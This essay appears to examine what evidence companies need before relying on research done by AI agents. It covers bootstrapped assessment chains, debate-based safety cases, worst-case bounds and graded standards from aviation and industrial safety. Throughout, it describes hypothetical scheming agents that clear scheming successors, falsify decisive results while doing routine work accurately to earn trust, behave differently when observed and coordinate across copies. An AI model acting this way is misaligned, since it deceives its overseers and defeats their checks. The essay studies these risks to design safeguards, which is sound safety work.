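Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which developers first establish that an initial agent, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps human researchers assess Agent 1, Agent 1 helps them assess Agent 2, and so on, up to systems far more capable than people. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agent to manage.

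Suppose each step has a 1% chance of clearing a scheming successor, perhaps because 10% of successors would be scheming and the assessment would miss 10% of those. The chance of at least one such mistake in ten steps is then about 9.6%.

If one result in an ordinary series of ten is false, the other nine are still good. But in the chain, a scheming agent would help assess its successor and might deliberately clear another schemer. If every generation after a mistake is also scheming, the expected number of scheming generations among the ten is about 0.53, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one generation.

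The chance of a mistake may also grow from one step to the next. Bowkis and colleagues expect safety research to become harder to supervise, because more capable agents will design more elaborate experiments and have more ways to misbehave. If the chance of a mistake starts at 0.1% and doubles at every step, the chance of at least one mistake in seven steps is about 12%, and roughly half of that comes from the seventh step. Success in the first six steps would therefore be weak evidence that the seventh will also succeed.

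The chain can also fail when Agent 1 is not scheming, because an honest but overconfident agent could mistakenly clear a scheming successor. Bowkis and colleagues note that if Agent 1 will do safety research, the assessment of Agent 1 must cover both whether it is scheming and whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent 2.

Science usually recovers from its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned it after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905, and the delay did little harm. In the chain, however, agents wrongly accepted as safe would do much of the later research.

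### When averages are enough

Many research decisions don't need a guarantee against rare failures. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a "low-stakes" setting, in which people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and only care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Result A roughly fits this setting, since the company would notice faulty data loaders and could retrain the agent.

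Christiano also gave a more formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before the system can learn from a given one, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a fully aligned system, to grow no faster than in proportion to

ρ*k*√*T*.

Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the shortfall per decision shrinks over time. If ρ is 10 researcher-days and *k* is 100, the formula, without its constant of proportionality, gives a shortfall of one researcher-day per decision over a million decisions and 0.1 over 100 million. For decisions like the one based on Result C, ρ is a billion researcher-days. Even if the company could retrain after every decision, the formula would allow a total shortfall equal to a thousand catastrophes over a million decisions.

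The argument assumes that the system can't corrupt its own training or seize resources before retraining corrects it. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expected something similar to hold for them.

It also assumes that the training signal is right. If human judges keep approving the same kind of faulty result, retraining won't remove it. Christiano accepted that thousands of small, low-stakes decisions could still add up to disaster if people didn't understand the changes they produced. Even where a good average is enough, the company has to be able to tell whether the average is good.

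### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use the low-stakes setting to outline an argument a company could give for using a research agent somewhat more capable than people. Their main example of harm is an agent sabotaging research by producing false results. The agent runs in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take people a week or two. It then sends back a paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

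The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a judge decides who won, and training rewards them accordingly. The judge is a model that imitates human judgment. In the version that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one system breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability. The aim is to make honesty the best strategy for both. The safety case then rests on four claims:

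1. Training has brought the systems close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the company uses the agent, continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

To defend the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They suppose that sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions and ask whether the agent could take that many in one run.

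They give no figures, but suppose a run contains 1,000 actions and each has an independent 1% chance (ε) of being bad. The agent would take about ten bad actions per run. Its chance of taking enough to commit sabotage is about 0.3% if sabotage requires 20 bad actions, but almost 100% if it requires only one.

A scheming agent's errors might not be independent, and a low average error rate doesn't stop them from being concentrated in one run. If each run has 1,000 actions, an average error rate (ε) of 1% over 100 runs allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to make every action in one run bad. Training during the run might prevent this. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for separate runs to coordinate, although Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

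The third and fourth claims fail when a single action can be disastrous. The fourth fails by definition, because *Z* is one. The third fails because the company can't let a disaster happen and then retrain the agent. The company would need other evidence that the agent wasn't faking good behaviour in training and would behave the same way in new situations. The first two claims might still be true, but they only limit how often the agent errs in training.

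Buhl and colleagues suggest some ways to extend the argument. The agent could propose many actions, and debate could assess them before the agent took any. Human judges may also be less likely to miss serious errors than trivial ones, so the errors that remain might be harmless. Buhl and colleagues are far from confident in these ideas, and they don't think current techniques support a strong safety case even when the stakes are low.

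They also hope that early systems could do essential safety research in low-stakes conditions, before anyone builds a system too dangerous for this approach. But the stakes depend on how the company uses the research. One bad line of code in a sealed datacentre may do no harm, but a single false conclusion could cause harm if the company releases its next model because the agent's paper reported that the model wasn't scheming.

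The proposed safeguard is to have a specially trained version of the model debate the paper several times, and to use the paper only if it passes every time. This should catch occasional lapses, but an error that the judge consistently overlooks could pass every debate.

### When averages mislead

Imagine that the company's agents produce 10,000 results in a year, with these errors:

| | Results | Errors | Accuracy |
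|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,900 | 60 | 99.4% |
| Decisive | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

The agents are right 99% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on the decisive results, which make up 1% of the total. An auditor who checked 100 results at random would expect to see one decisive result and would have about a 37% chance of seeing none. If the agents made no routine errors, their overall accuracy would rise to 99.6%, but they would still get 40% of the decisive results wrong.

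Process reliabilism doesn't settle whether a decisive result comes from a process that is 99% reliable or 60% reliable, because the same result can be described as the output of different processes. This is another case of the generality problem. A person who looks out of a window and recognises a maple tree is using vision, but also vision in daylight, vision through glass and the recognition of trees by their leaves. Each description covers a different class of beliefs, with a different share of true ones. In "The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" (1998), Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled way to choose among such descriptions.

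The decision a company faces helps it choose which figure to use. The company wants to know how often results are wrong when it would use them the way it plans to use Result C, so 60% is a better guide than 99%. But if few of the decisive results concern powerful models, even 60% could be a poor guide to Result C.

Analysts can also fail to divide the test problems in the way that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, reported that GPT-4 got perfect results on coding problems from before 5 September 2021 and solved none of the later ones. It had apparently memorised the older problems. An average over both groups would have been a poor estimate of its accuracy on either, and nobody would think to divide the problems by date unless they suspected memorisation.

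Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for how models misbehave in real use. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Agents may do worse on decisive questions because those questions are harder or have fewer good tests. In that case, the company can find the problem by checking a separate sample of decisive results. This check may not work if the agent behaves differently when the stakes are high. A scheming agent would have a reason to do routine work accurately to earn trust, and to give false results only on decisions it cares about.

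The company could try to hide from an agent which results it plans to use, so that the agent couldn't falsify any without risking being caught in a test. That seems feasible for work on data loaders, but a request to find out whether the company's next model is scheming would be much harder to disguise.

### The case for bounding the worst case

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety research needs a different standard of evidence from other AI research, and proposes a code of practice to provide one. Most AI research shows what a system can do and reports its average performance, but safety research has to show what a system will not do, even under pressure, and limit how bad the worst outcomes can be. Navaie treats these two requirements as separate because a study might search for dangerous behaviour but report only the average result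 of its attacks.

A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but the remaining 0.1% of cases could include a catastrophe. Navaie therefore thinks a safety researcher learns more from the failures than from the success rate. Researchers can't let a dangerous system fail just to see what happens, and the system may hide its faults during tests.

Navaie cites the aircraft designers' target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours only as an analogy. Such a number would not be meaningful for AI, because researchers lack failure statistics, a clear list of failure types and stable systems. Navaie concludes from aviation that evidence should be stronger when a possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse.

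In a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, Navaie found four that reported worst-case or adversarial results, all from subfields that specialise in such testing. None cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers are too few to describe a field, and Navaie classified them alone.

Navaie also says that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. This can be true, but a pass can still lower the total chance that a model is unsafe. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe, a 5% chance of being openly unsafe and a 5% chance of being deceptive. Safe models pass the test 95% of the time, openly unsafe ones 20% of the time and deceptive ones always. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive rises from 5% to 5.5%, but the total chance that it is unsafe falls from 10% to 6.6%.

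### Does expected loss already count rare disasters?

Navaie's complaint applies to average accuracy, which counts every error equally, but not to expected loss, which weights each error by the harm it does. If a routine error loses 10 researcher-days and a decisive one loses a million, the 40 decisive errors in the earlier example account for more than 99.99% of the losses. An executive minimising expected loss would therefore give little weight to the overall accuracy of 99%. The threshold of 3 in a million for Result C also came from an ordinary expected-value calculation, with no special rule for catastrophes.

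If the company knew the probabilities and the losses, it wouldn't need a separate rule about worst cases. Judging options only by their worst possible outcome would be a mistake, because it ignores how likely those outcomes are. It also wouldn't help the company choose if holding the model back could end in the same disaster as releasing it.

But the company doesn't know the probabilities, and it may not be able to estimate them from its past losses. Suppose one decision in 100,000 leads to a loss of a billion researcher-days. The expected loss is 10,000 researcher-days per decision, yet after 1,000 decisions there is a 99% chance that the company has recorded no loss.

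Expert forecasts don't solve this. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither comparable past events nor an accepted theory to work from. In a 2022 forecasting tournament they describe, the median AI expert put the chance of such extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

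A forecaster's general record is also poor evidence about her estimates of tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, they would each need to make about 100 million forecasts before the better forecaster was 95% likely to have the higher score.

For Result C, an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. A single event can reveal that an estimate was too low, but that event may be the disaster itself. If an agent assigns a probability of 1 in a million to events whose true probability is 1 in 10,000, its users will see about 10,000 such forecasts, on average, before one of the events happens and reveals the error.

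Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these forecasts to justify public policy, because governments owe people an explanation for costly rules. They accept that companies may find the forecasts helpful. A company that declines to put a number on the chance of scheming must still judge whether it is low enough, because releasing the model makes sense only if it is.

The company could instead use a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the cautious rule of judging each option by its lowest expected value in the range.

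Suppose the company can say only that the chance of scheming is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. Releasing the model then has an expected gain of about 99,000 researcher-days at the lower end of that range and an expected loss of about 9.9 million at the upper end. If holding the model back is safe, the rule favours holding it back. Further evidence that the chance might be tiny would matter only if it also lowered the upper end.

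This seems the best reason to demand a tail guarantee for Result C. The company only has to admit that it doesn't know the probability of disaster well and that underestimating it would be much worse than overestimating it. It doesn't have to think that disasters matter more than their probability and severity imply. Someone who found the upper end of the probability range far-fetched could reasonably give it less weight than Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does, but she would still need a reason to dismiss it, and the agents' average accuracy on other work doesn't give her one.

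### Does aversion to risk justify a stricter standard?

Some philosophers think it can be rational to be more cautious than expected utility theory allows, even when the probabilities are known. Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* that a rational person may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst possible outcome.

The Allais paradox helps explain the appeal of this view. Many people would choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of these people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility. According to a review of *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak responds by rejecting standard expected utility theory, rather than calling these preferences irrational or redescribing the choices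 to make them consistent.

On Buchak's theory, a person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. The function represents her attitude to risk. In *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), *r* must be continuous and strictly increasing, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the theory gives the same answers as expected utility. A cautious person's *r* gives less weight to improvements that are likely but not certain.

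Accepting a result without a check leads to a loss of *L* with probability *p* and a gain of *G* otherwise. Its risk-weighted value is

−*L* + *r*(1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*).

Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when this is zero or more. When no check is available, this rule gives the following thresholds for the three example results.

| Attitude to risk | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
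| *r*(*x*) = *x* (expected utility) | 33% | 4.8% | 1 in 10,000 |
| *r*(*x*) = *x*² | 18% | 2.4% | 1 in 20,000 |
| *r*(*x*) = 1 − √(1 − *x*) | 11% | 0.23% | 1 in 100 million |

The middle row represents someone quite cautious, who values a 50% chance of $100 the same as a certain $25 (if she values each dollar equally). Her threshold for Result C is half the usual one, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about *L*. In the last row, the threshold is 10,000 times stricter. Buchak's theory allows both attitudes, so a company can't use it to decide how much extra caution is right.

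Buchak's theory of rational choice permits extra caution but doesn't require it. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts maximising expected utility as sufficient for rational preferences. An executive may therefore demand a stricter threshold without being irrational, but she can't use the theory to show that a colleague who disagrees is making a mistake.

The choice of *r* also doesn't matter when every option could end in the same enormous loss. Because *r* is strictly increasing, the best option is then the one with the lowest probability of disaster, as under expected utility.

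Bottomley and Williamson (2024) object in *Rational risk‐aversion* that the theory violates Betweenness, the principle that if two options are worth the same to someone, a random choice between them should be worth that much too. The person in the middle row is indifferent between a certain $25 and an even chance of $100. But if she tosses a coin to decide which to take, under the theory the coin toss is worth only $18.75 to her.

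They also complain that neither Buchak's theory nor expected utility allows a person's attitude to risk to depend on the stakes. If the value of every outcome is multiplied by a thousand, both theories still recommend the same choice. So neither supports someone who accepts ordinary gambles at their expected value but wants an extra margin of safety for catastrophes.

### What could supply a bound?

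Navaie concedes that testing can't provide comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are practically unlimited. Testing therefore can't establish a bound that holds for every input. Testers can still use a random sample to put an upper limit on the failure rate, however many inputs are possible, provided that the sample is representative and large enough.

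A formal proof can set a bound that holds for every input. In 2017, Guy Katz and co-authors proved properties of small neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that a network's score for a particular piece of advice stayed below a set limit whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The proofs covered every input that fitted this description, but each network had only 300 hidden units, far fewer than a current language model has.

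Size is only part of the difficulty. For Result A, people can state what the loader should do and prove that it does so, assuming that the hardware works. For Result C, they would first need a formal definition of scheming, and Buhl and colleagues describe scheming as hard to conceptualise and formalise.

Some harms also depend on circumstances that a proof about a model wouldn't cover. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a phishing email may look like an ordinary one. It may be malicious because of the web page it links to, which isn't shown to the model. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents. It matters less for scheming, which concerns the model's own objectives. But a proof that a model never writes certain sentences wouldn't show that nobody can use its other sentences to do harm.

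Debate could provide a bound on how often an agent is wrong, if its assumptions hold. Buhl and colleagues want mathematical proof for some steps, including that honest debate gives nearly the same answers as an imaginary, exhaustive debate in which a judge considers every possible argument. Other steps depend on experiments or on research that nobody has done yet:

- The agent must not avoid strategies in training to prevent the training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues call evidence of this an exploration guarantee and don't know how to get a robust one.
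- A dishonest debater must not be able to win with an argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find.
- Small changes in the probabilities that the debaters assign must not change the conclusion. If they do, the proposed method gives no answer, which is safe but unhelpful.
- The human judgments that the training imitates must not be systematically wrong about the relevant questions.

Even if all this works, combining the answers into a safety assessment remains a problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities from correlated evidence. Somebody also has to judge how relevant each experiment is to the new model, which may be almost as hard as answering the original question.

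Researchers are also developing ways to estimate the frequency of behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary tests. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested one such method, importance sampling, on small language models. Testers search for inputs that produce the rare behaviour, test those heavily, and then correct for how seldom they occur. For example, suppose a phrase appears in one request in a million and makes a model misbehave half the time. Testers can include the phrase in 1,000 requests, see about 500 failures, and estimate that it causes one failure in every two million ordinary requests.

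This takes far fewer tests than waiting for the phrase to turn up, but it measures only the triggers that testers find. If another phrase causes the same behaviour a hundred times as often, the estimate will be far too low, and the data may show no sign of the error. The method also requires a precise description of the inputs the model will receive, which nobody has for a model that will do open-ended work.

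In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and co-authors measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful response, tracked how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added requests, and extended the trend to much larger numbers of requests. A developer can use this method to predict that a model which behaved well in a small trial will probably misbehave among millions of users. The prediction depends on the trend continuing and on later requests resembling the earlier ones.

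Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case where extrapolation to unseen disasters does work. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, because they can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their size. The same method might not work for estimating the chance of a catastrophic deception from the number of small lies a model tells. Unlike an asteroid, a scheming model might change its behavior because it is being observed, and tell no small lies at all.

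## How could requirements be graded by stakes in practice?

Engineers in several fields approve systems whose worst failures are too rare to measure. They sort possible failures by how much harm each would do, and ask for stronger evidence where the harm would be greater. Automated research has no established scheme like this, though there are proposals for one. The older engineering schemes show what grading can and can't achieve.

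### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failures in large aircraft by their effects. Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class of failure.

| Class | Effect on the people aboard | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
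| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each limit is a hundred times stricter than the one before. The rule *c*/(*dL*) would give the same steps if each class of failure were a hundred times worse than the last and the cost and effectiveness of checks stayed the same.

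The limit of one in a billion applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall aim is at most one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failures that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. An overall allowance divided among the parts is called an error budget, and it depends on a complete list of those parts. If the aircraft really had 1,000 such failures, each could meet its limit while the aircraft's overall rate was ten times the aim.

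Two other FAA rules rely less on estimated probabilities. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the FAA makes very few exceptions for failures engineers consider improbable. Manufacturers must also limit how long a dangerous failure can stay hidden. For example, a broken backup pump does no harm until the main pump breaks too. One way to comply is to inspect the backup often enough that its failure rate multiplied by the time between inspections is at most 1 in 1,000.

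Numerical limits suit parts that wear out at known rates, but software fails when it meets conditions its designers got wrong. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system in every possible state, so it lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process instead. The worse a failure would be, the more rigorous that process must be.

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes its five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level A has the most objectives and level E has none, according to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*, and some objectives require someone other than the person who produced the work to verify it. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program, and at level A they must also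 show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. None of these objectives requires developers to measure a failure rate, even to check that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

### Industrial safety equipment

IEC 61508, an international standard that Ladkin (2008) dates to 1997, sets failure rates for electronic safety equipment, such as a device that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, lists the limits for equipment that has to act no more than once a year. At level 1, the equipment may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 of the times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so at level 4 the range is once in 10,000 to once in 100,000.

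IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes quantitative and qualitative methods for choosing a level. A simple quantitative method starts from the accident rate the operator will accept. If dangerous pressure surges happen once a year and the operator will accept one explosion in 5,000 years, the shutdown device may fail in at most one surge in 5,000, which requires level 3. If surges happened ten times a year, the device would have to be ten times more reliable. Similarly, a deception probe (Result B) that misses 1% of deceptive answers protects a company far better from a model that rarely tries to deceive than from one that tries every day.

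The numerical limits apply to random hardware faults. For software, IEC 61508 recommends development methods for each level, much as DO-178C does.

British regulators also consider the cost of reducing a risk. Ladkin notes that the Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a company has made a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that in the nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. An operator cannot justify exceeding the upper limit by arguing that the plant is very profitable.

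### Does a stricter process mean fewer failures?

Critics object that following a stricter process doesn't establish a lower failure rate. John McDermid and David Pumfrey argued in "Software Safety: Why Is There No Consensus?" (2001) that safety standards disagree about which methods to require, and that there was little evidence of how much those methods reduce failures. Levy and Perl make a similar complaint about AI regulation, that a company's documents about its process contain no claim about the system's behaviour that a test could disprove.

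Levy and Perl repeat a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178C. Even if this is true, it doesn't show how much of the safety came from the standard's stricter process, because those aircraft also had trained pilots and backup systems. The claim also leaves out software that did what its specification required when the specification was dangerous. For example, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

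A better defence is that process requirements direct effort to where mistakes would do most harm, which is sensible even if nobody can say how many mistakes they prevent. The FAA considers meeting its own numbers to be some evidence that a design complies, but not necessarily enough. This defence justifies requiring more work for level A software, but not inferring that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

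Aviation could at least collect evidence once planes were in service. If airliners fly a billion hours without a crash caused by faulty software, the rule of three puts the rate of such crashes below about 3 in a billion hours. AI companies replace their agents too often to build up a record like that.

### Models that inform decisions

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computer models used to evaluate medical devices. It is closer to the problem of automated research because it grades the evidence people use to make a decision. The user first states the question and the exact role the model will play in answering it. She then rates how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The higher these two ratings are together, the more thoroughly she must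 verify and validate the model.

Tina Morrison and co-authors illustrated the method in 2019 with a model of how a pump damages blood cells. They considered two uses for the same pump: keeping blood moving during heart surgery and supporting a failing heart for much longer. The second use required stronger evidence, although the model was the same.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the same two factors in draft guidance on AI models that support regulatory decisions about drugs. In one of its examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which patients can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. The FDA rates this use as high-risk. In another example, an AI system checks the fill level of drug vials. The manufacturer also measures the contents of some vials directly, so the AI system has less influence.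 If a model isn't credible enough for its role, a company can strengthen the evidence for the model or add other evidence so that less depends on the model. The draft doesn't cover the use of AI to discover drugs, and drugs found this way still have to go through trials.

The earlier calculation can include a result's influence, which is the probability *i* that a false result leads to the wrong decision. The expected loss from a false result is then *iL* instead of *L*, and the threshold for accepting it unchecked becomes *c*/(*diL*). Result C is the claim that the next model is not scheming. Suppose other evidence would stop the release 99 times in 100 when C is false. Then *i* is 0.01, and the threshold for C rises from 3 in a million to about 3 in 10,000. But if the other evidence shares a false assumption with C, *i* may be close to 1.

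### Proposals for AI

Navaie proposes a code for AI safety research with four tiers:

- For exploratory work, researchers label conjectures as such, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest.
- For claims that steer further research, they also plan the analysis in advance, report negative results and provide what others need to replicate the work.
- For claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, they need independent replication or an outside attempt to break the result.
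- For claims that justify deployment or governance decisions, the whole code applies.

Result B would probably belong to the third tier and Result C to the fourth.

Current research falls far short of the upper tiers. Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot survey discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%.

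Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of the code's principles, and concludes that every group of papers scored near zero on independent verification and structured accounting of uncertainty. The scores support this only for uncertainty, because three of the four groups averaged between 0.75 and 1 on verification, where 1 means partial compliance. Navaie acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow the code hold up better, so the objection to process standards applies to the code too.

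Levy and Perl would grade systems by results instead. A public authority fixes two parameters: δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. A tester then estimates an upper bound on the failure rate within ε, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, since both involve accepting some accidents for the sake of other benefits. They think the developer shouldn't choose δ.

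The authority can divide δ among different conditions. If condition *i* arises with frequency ω*ᵢ* and the system then fails with probability *Pᵢ*, the requirement is

ω₁*P*₁ + ω₂*P*₂ + … ≤ δ.

This budget has the same weakness as an average. The agent whose data loaders had an average fault rate of 5% would pass with a δ of 11%, although 32% of its loaders for the unfamiliar file format were faulty. The authority therefore needs a separate limit for each condition, which the scheme allows.

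The proposal still requires measuring very low failure rates, which is difficult. It covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, so it wouldn't catch a model that misbehaves strategically. In its main example, a car's emergency brakes, the target is one failure in a billion hours, but the test estimates the chance of failure on an altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 in an hour, so comparing the two figures requires further assumptions. The more useful idea for automated research is that the people who built the system should not decide how much risk is acceptable.

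Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply an error budget to AI systems that improve themselves. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites part of itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test on new data, and limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. If that limit is δ, the test for attempt *k* may have a false-acceptance probability of at most

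δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)].

These allowances never add up to more than δ, however many changes the system tries. With a δ of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second about 0.8% and the tenth about 0.05%.

In one experiment, a system adjusted the settings of a small numerical program over 40 rounds. When it accepted any change that looked good in a quick screening test, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that did not improve the program. With the shared budget, none of 2,000 runs did, but the system needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler rule, which tested each change at the 5% level without a shared budget, also had no false acceptances and needed fewer evaluations than the shared budget did.

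The shared budget made more difference in simulations with noisier evidence, where it cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, but it also made the system miss useful improvements more often. In one case, a test would recognise a modest improvement 29% of the time with an allowance of 5%, but only 5% of the time with the tenth attempt's allowance.

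For a research laboratory, the rules for tracking the error budget may be more useful than the formula. The system has to set aside part of the budget for a test before it sees the result. Failed attempts count against the budget, a restart doesn't restore it, and the system can't alter the tests or the budget records. These rules would stop an agent from trying fifty probes and reporting the best one as if it were the only one. But the budget counts all false acceptances equally, and Wu and colleagues say it doesn't bound catastrophic losses. A company that used one budget for Results A and C would treat a faulty data loader as seriously as a scheming model.

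OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that a safety case should precede each frontier training run, the training of a model at the limit of what AI can do. Such a case would be hard to make. Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing. But developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training it, so a safety case written before training would have to rely on forecasts, and on safeguards that would still work if the forecasts were wrong. It could, for example, commit the company to pausing the run for tests at fixed points. The company would still need a second safety case before release.

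### Grading the three results

The table below illustrates one way a company could combine parts of these schemes. Nobody has tested this combination, and the boundaries between grades are arbitrary.

| Loss if the result is false | Example | What the company needs before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 researcher-days | Result A | Spot checks of the agent's recent work of the same kind |
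| 1,000 to 1 million | Result B | Independent replication |
| Over 1 million | Result C | Evidence about the result itself, which people have examined; a good record is never enough |

For Result A, the company might check the first 30 data loaders after any change to the agent, and one in twenty after that. If the agent writes 600 loaders in a year, this takes about 59 researcher-days instead of 600. If the company found two faults in the first 30, it would estimate a fault rate of about 7%, allowing for faults that the checks miss, which is below the 11% threshold. This estimate is rough, but even if the true rate were 20%, using a loader without checking it would take only 0.8 researcher-days more, on average, than checking it, and later spot checks would probably reveal the problem.

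To replicate Result B, a separate team would collect its own deceptive answers and test the probe on them, using agents that run on a different model. Suppose this takes 100 researcher-days and catches 90% of bad probes, while the ordinary check takes 20 and catches 60%. If the probe has a 5% chance of being bad, replicating it before use is worth 750 researcher-days on average and the ordinary check is worth 530. The ordinary check becomes the better choice if replication catches fewer than 68% of bad probes, which could happen if the two teams' agents miss the same problems.

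A probe may also stop working without anyone noticing, like the broken backup pump. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day, the FAA's limit on hidden failures would require retesting it every ten days.

For Result C, the good record of the agents that wrote the assessment would not be enough for the company to accept it. People would have to examine its main steps and the evidence about the model in question. The FAA's rule against single failures would also be useful. No single false assumption should be able to make the assessment wrong, so ten papers that share one assumption would fail the rule whatever odds they appeared to give. If all the company's evidence turned out to assume that the model can't recognise tests, the company would have to hold the model back, or give it so little authority that much less depends on whether C is true.

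### Results with the wrong label

A team that wants to avoid replication can describe its result as low-stakes. Navaie's answer is a lottery that selects some claims for independent verification, so that a laboratory can't choose which ones outsiders examine. But the lottery includes only claims in the two upper tiers, so it would never select a claim that a team has wrongly placed in a lower tier.

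Outsiders could sample work from every tier and check the labels as well as the results. Suppose replication takes 100 researcher-days and outsiders check one low-stakes label in twenty. A team that avoids replication by wrongly labeling its work low-stakes gains unless the penalty for getting caught exceeds about 2,000 researcher-days (100/0.05). That would be a severe penalty for a small team that may have made an honest mistake.

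Grading each use of a result would be simpler, since a result can later serve a purpose its authors never considered. Anyone who writes a release assessment would have to show that each finding it depends on meets the highest grade, whatever its earlier label. The original team would then gain little from labeling a finding falsely. Findings that could be wrong without changing the conclusion could keep their lower grade.

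A company could still divide one dangerous claim into many harmless-looking ones. The FAA warns that failures that are individually minor or major may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. A release assessment might likewise depend on 200 small findings, none of which could cause much harm if it alone were wrong. Somebody has to grade the assessment as a whole and set one error budget for all its parts.

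### Who estimates the loss?

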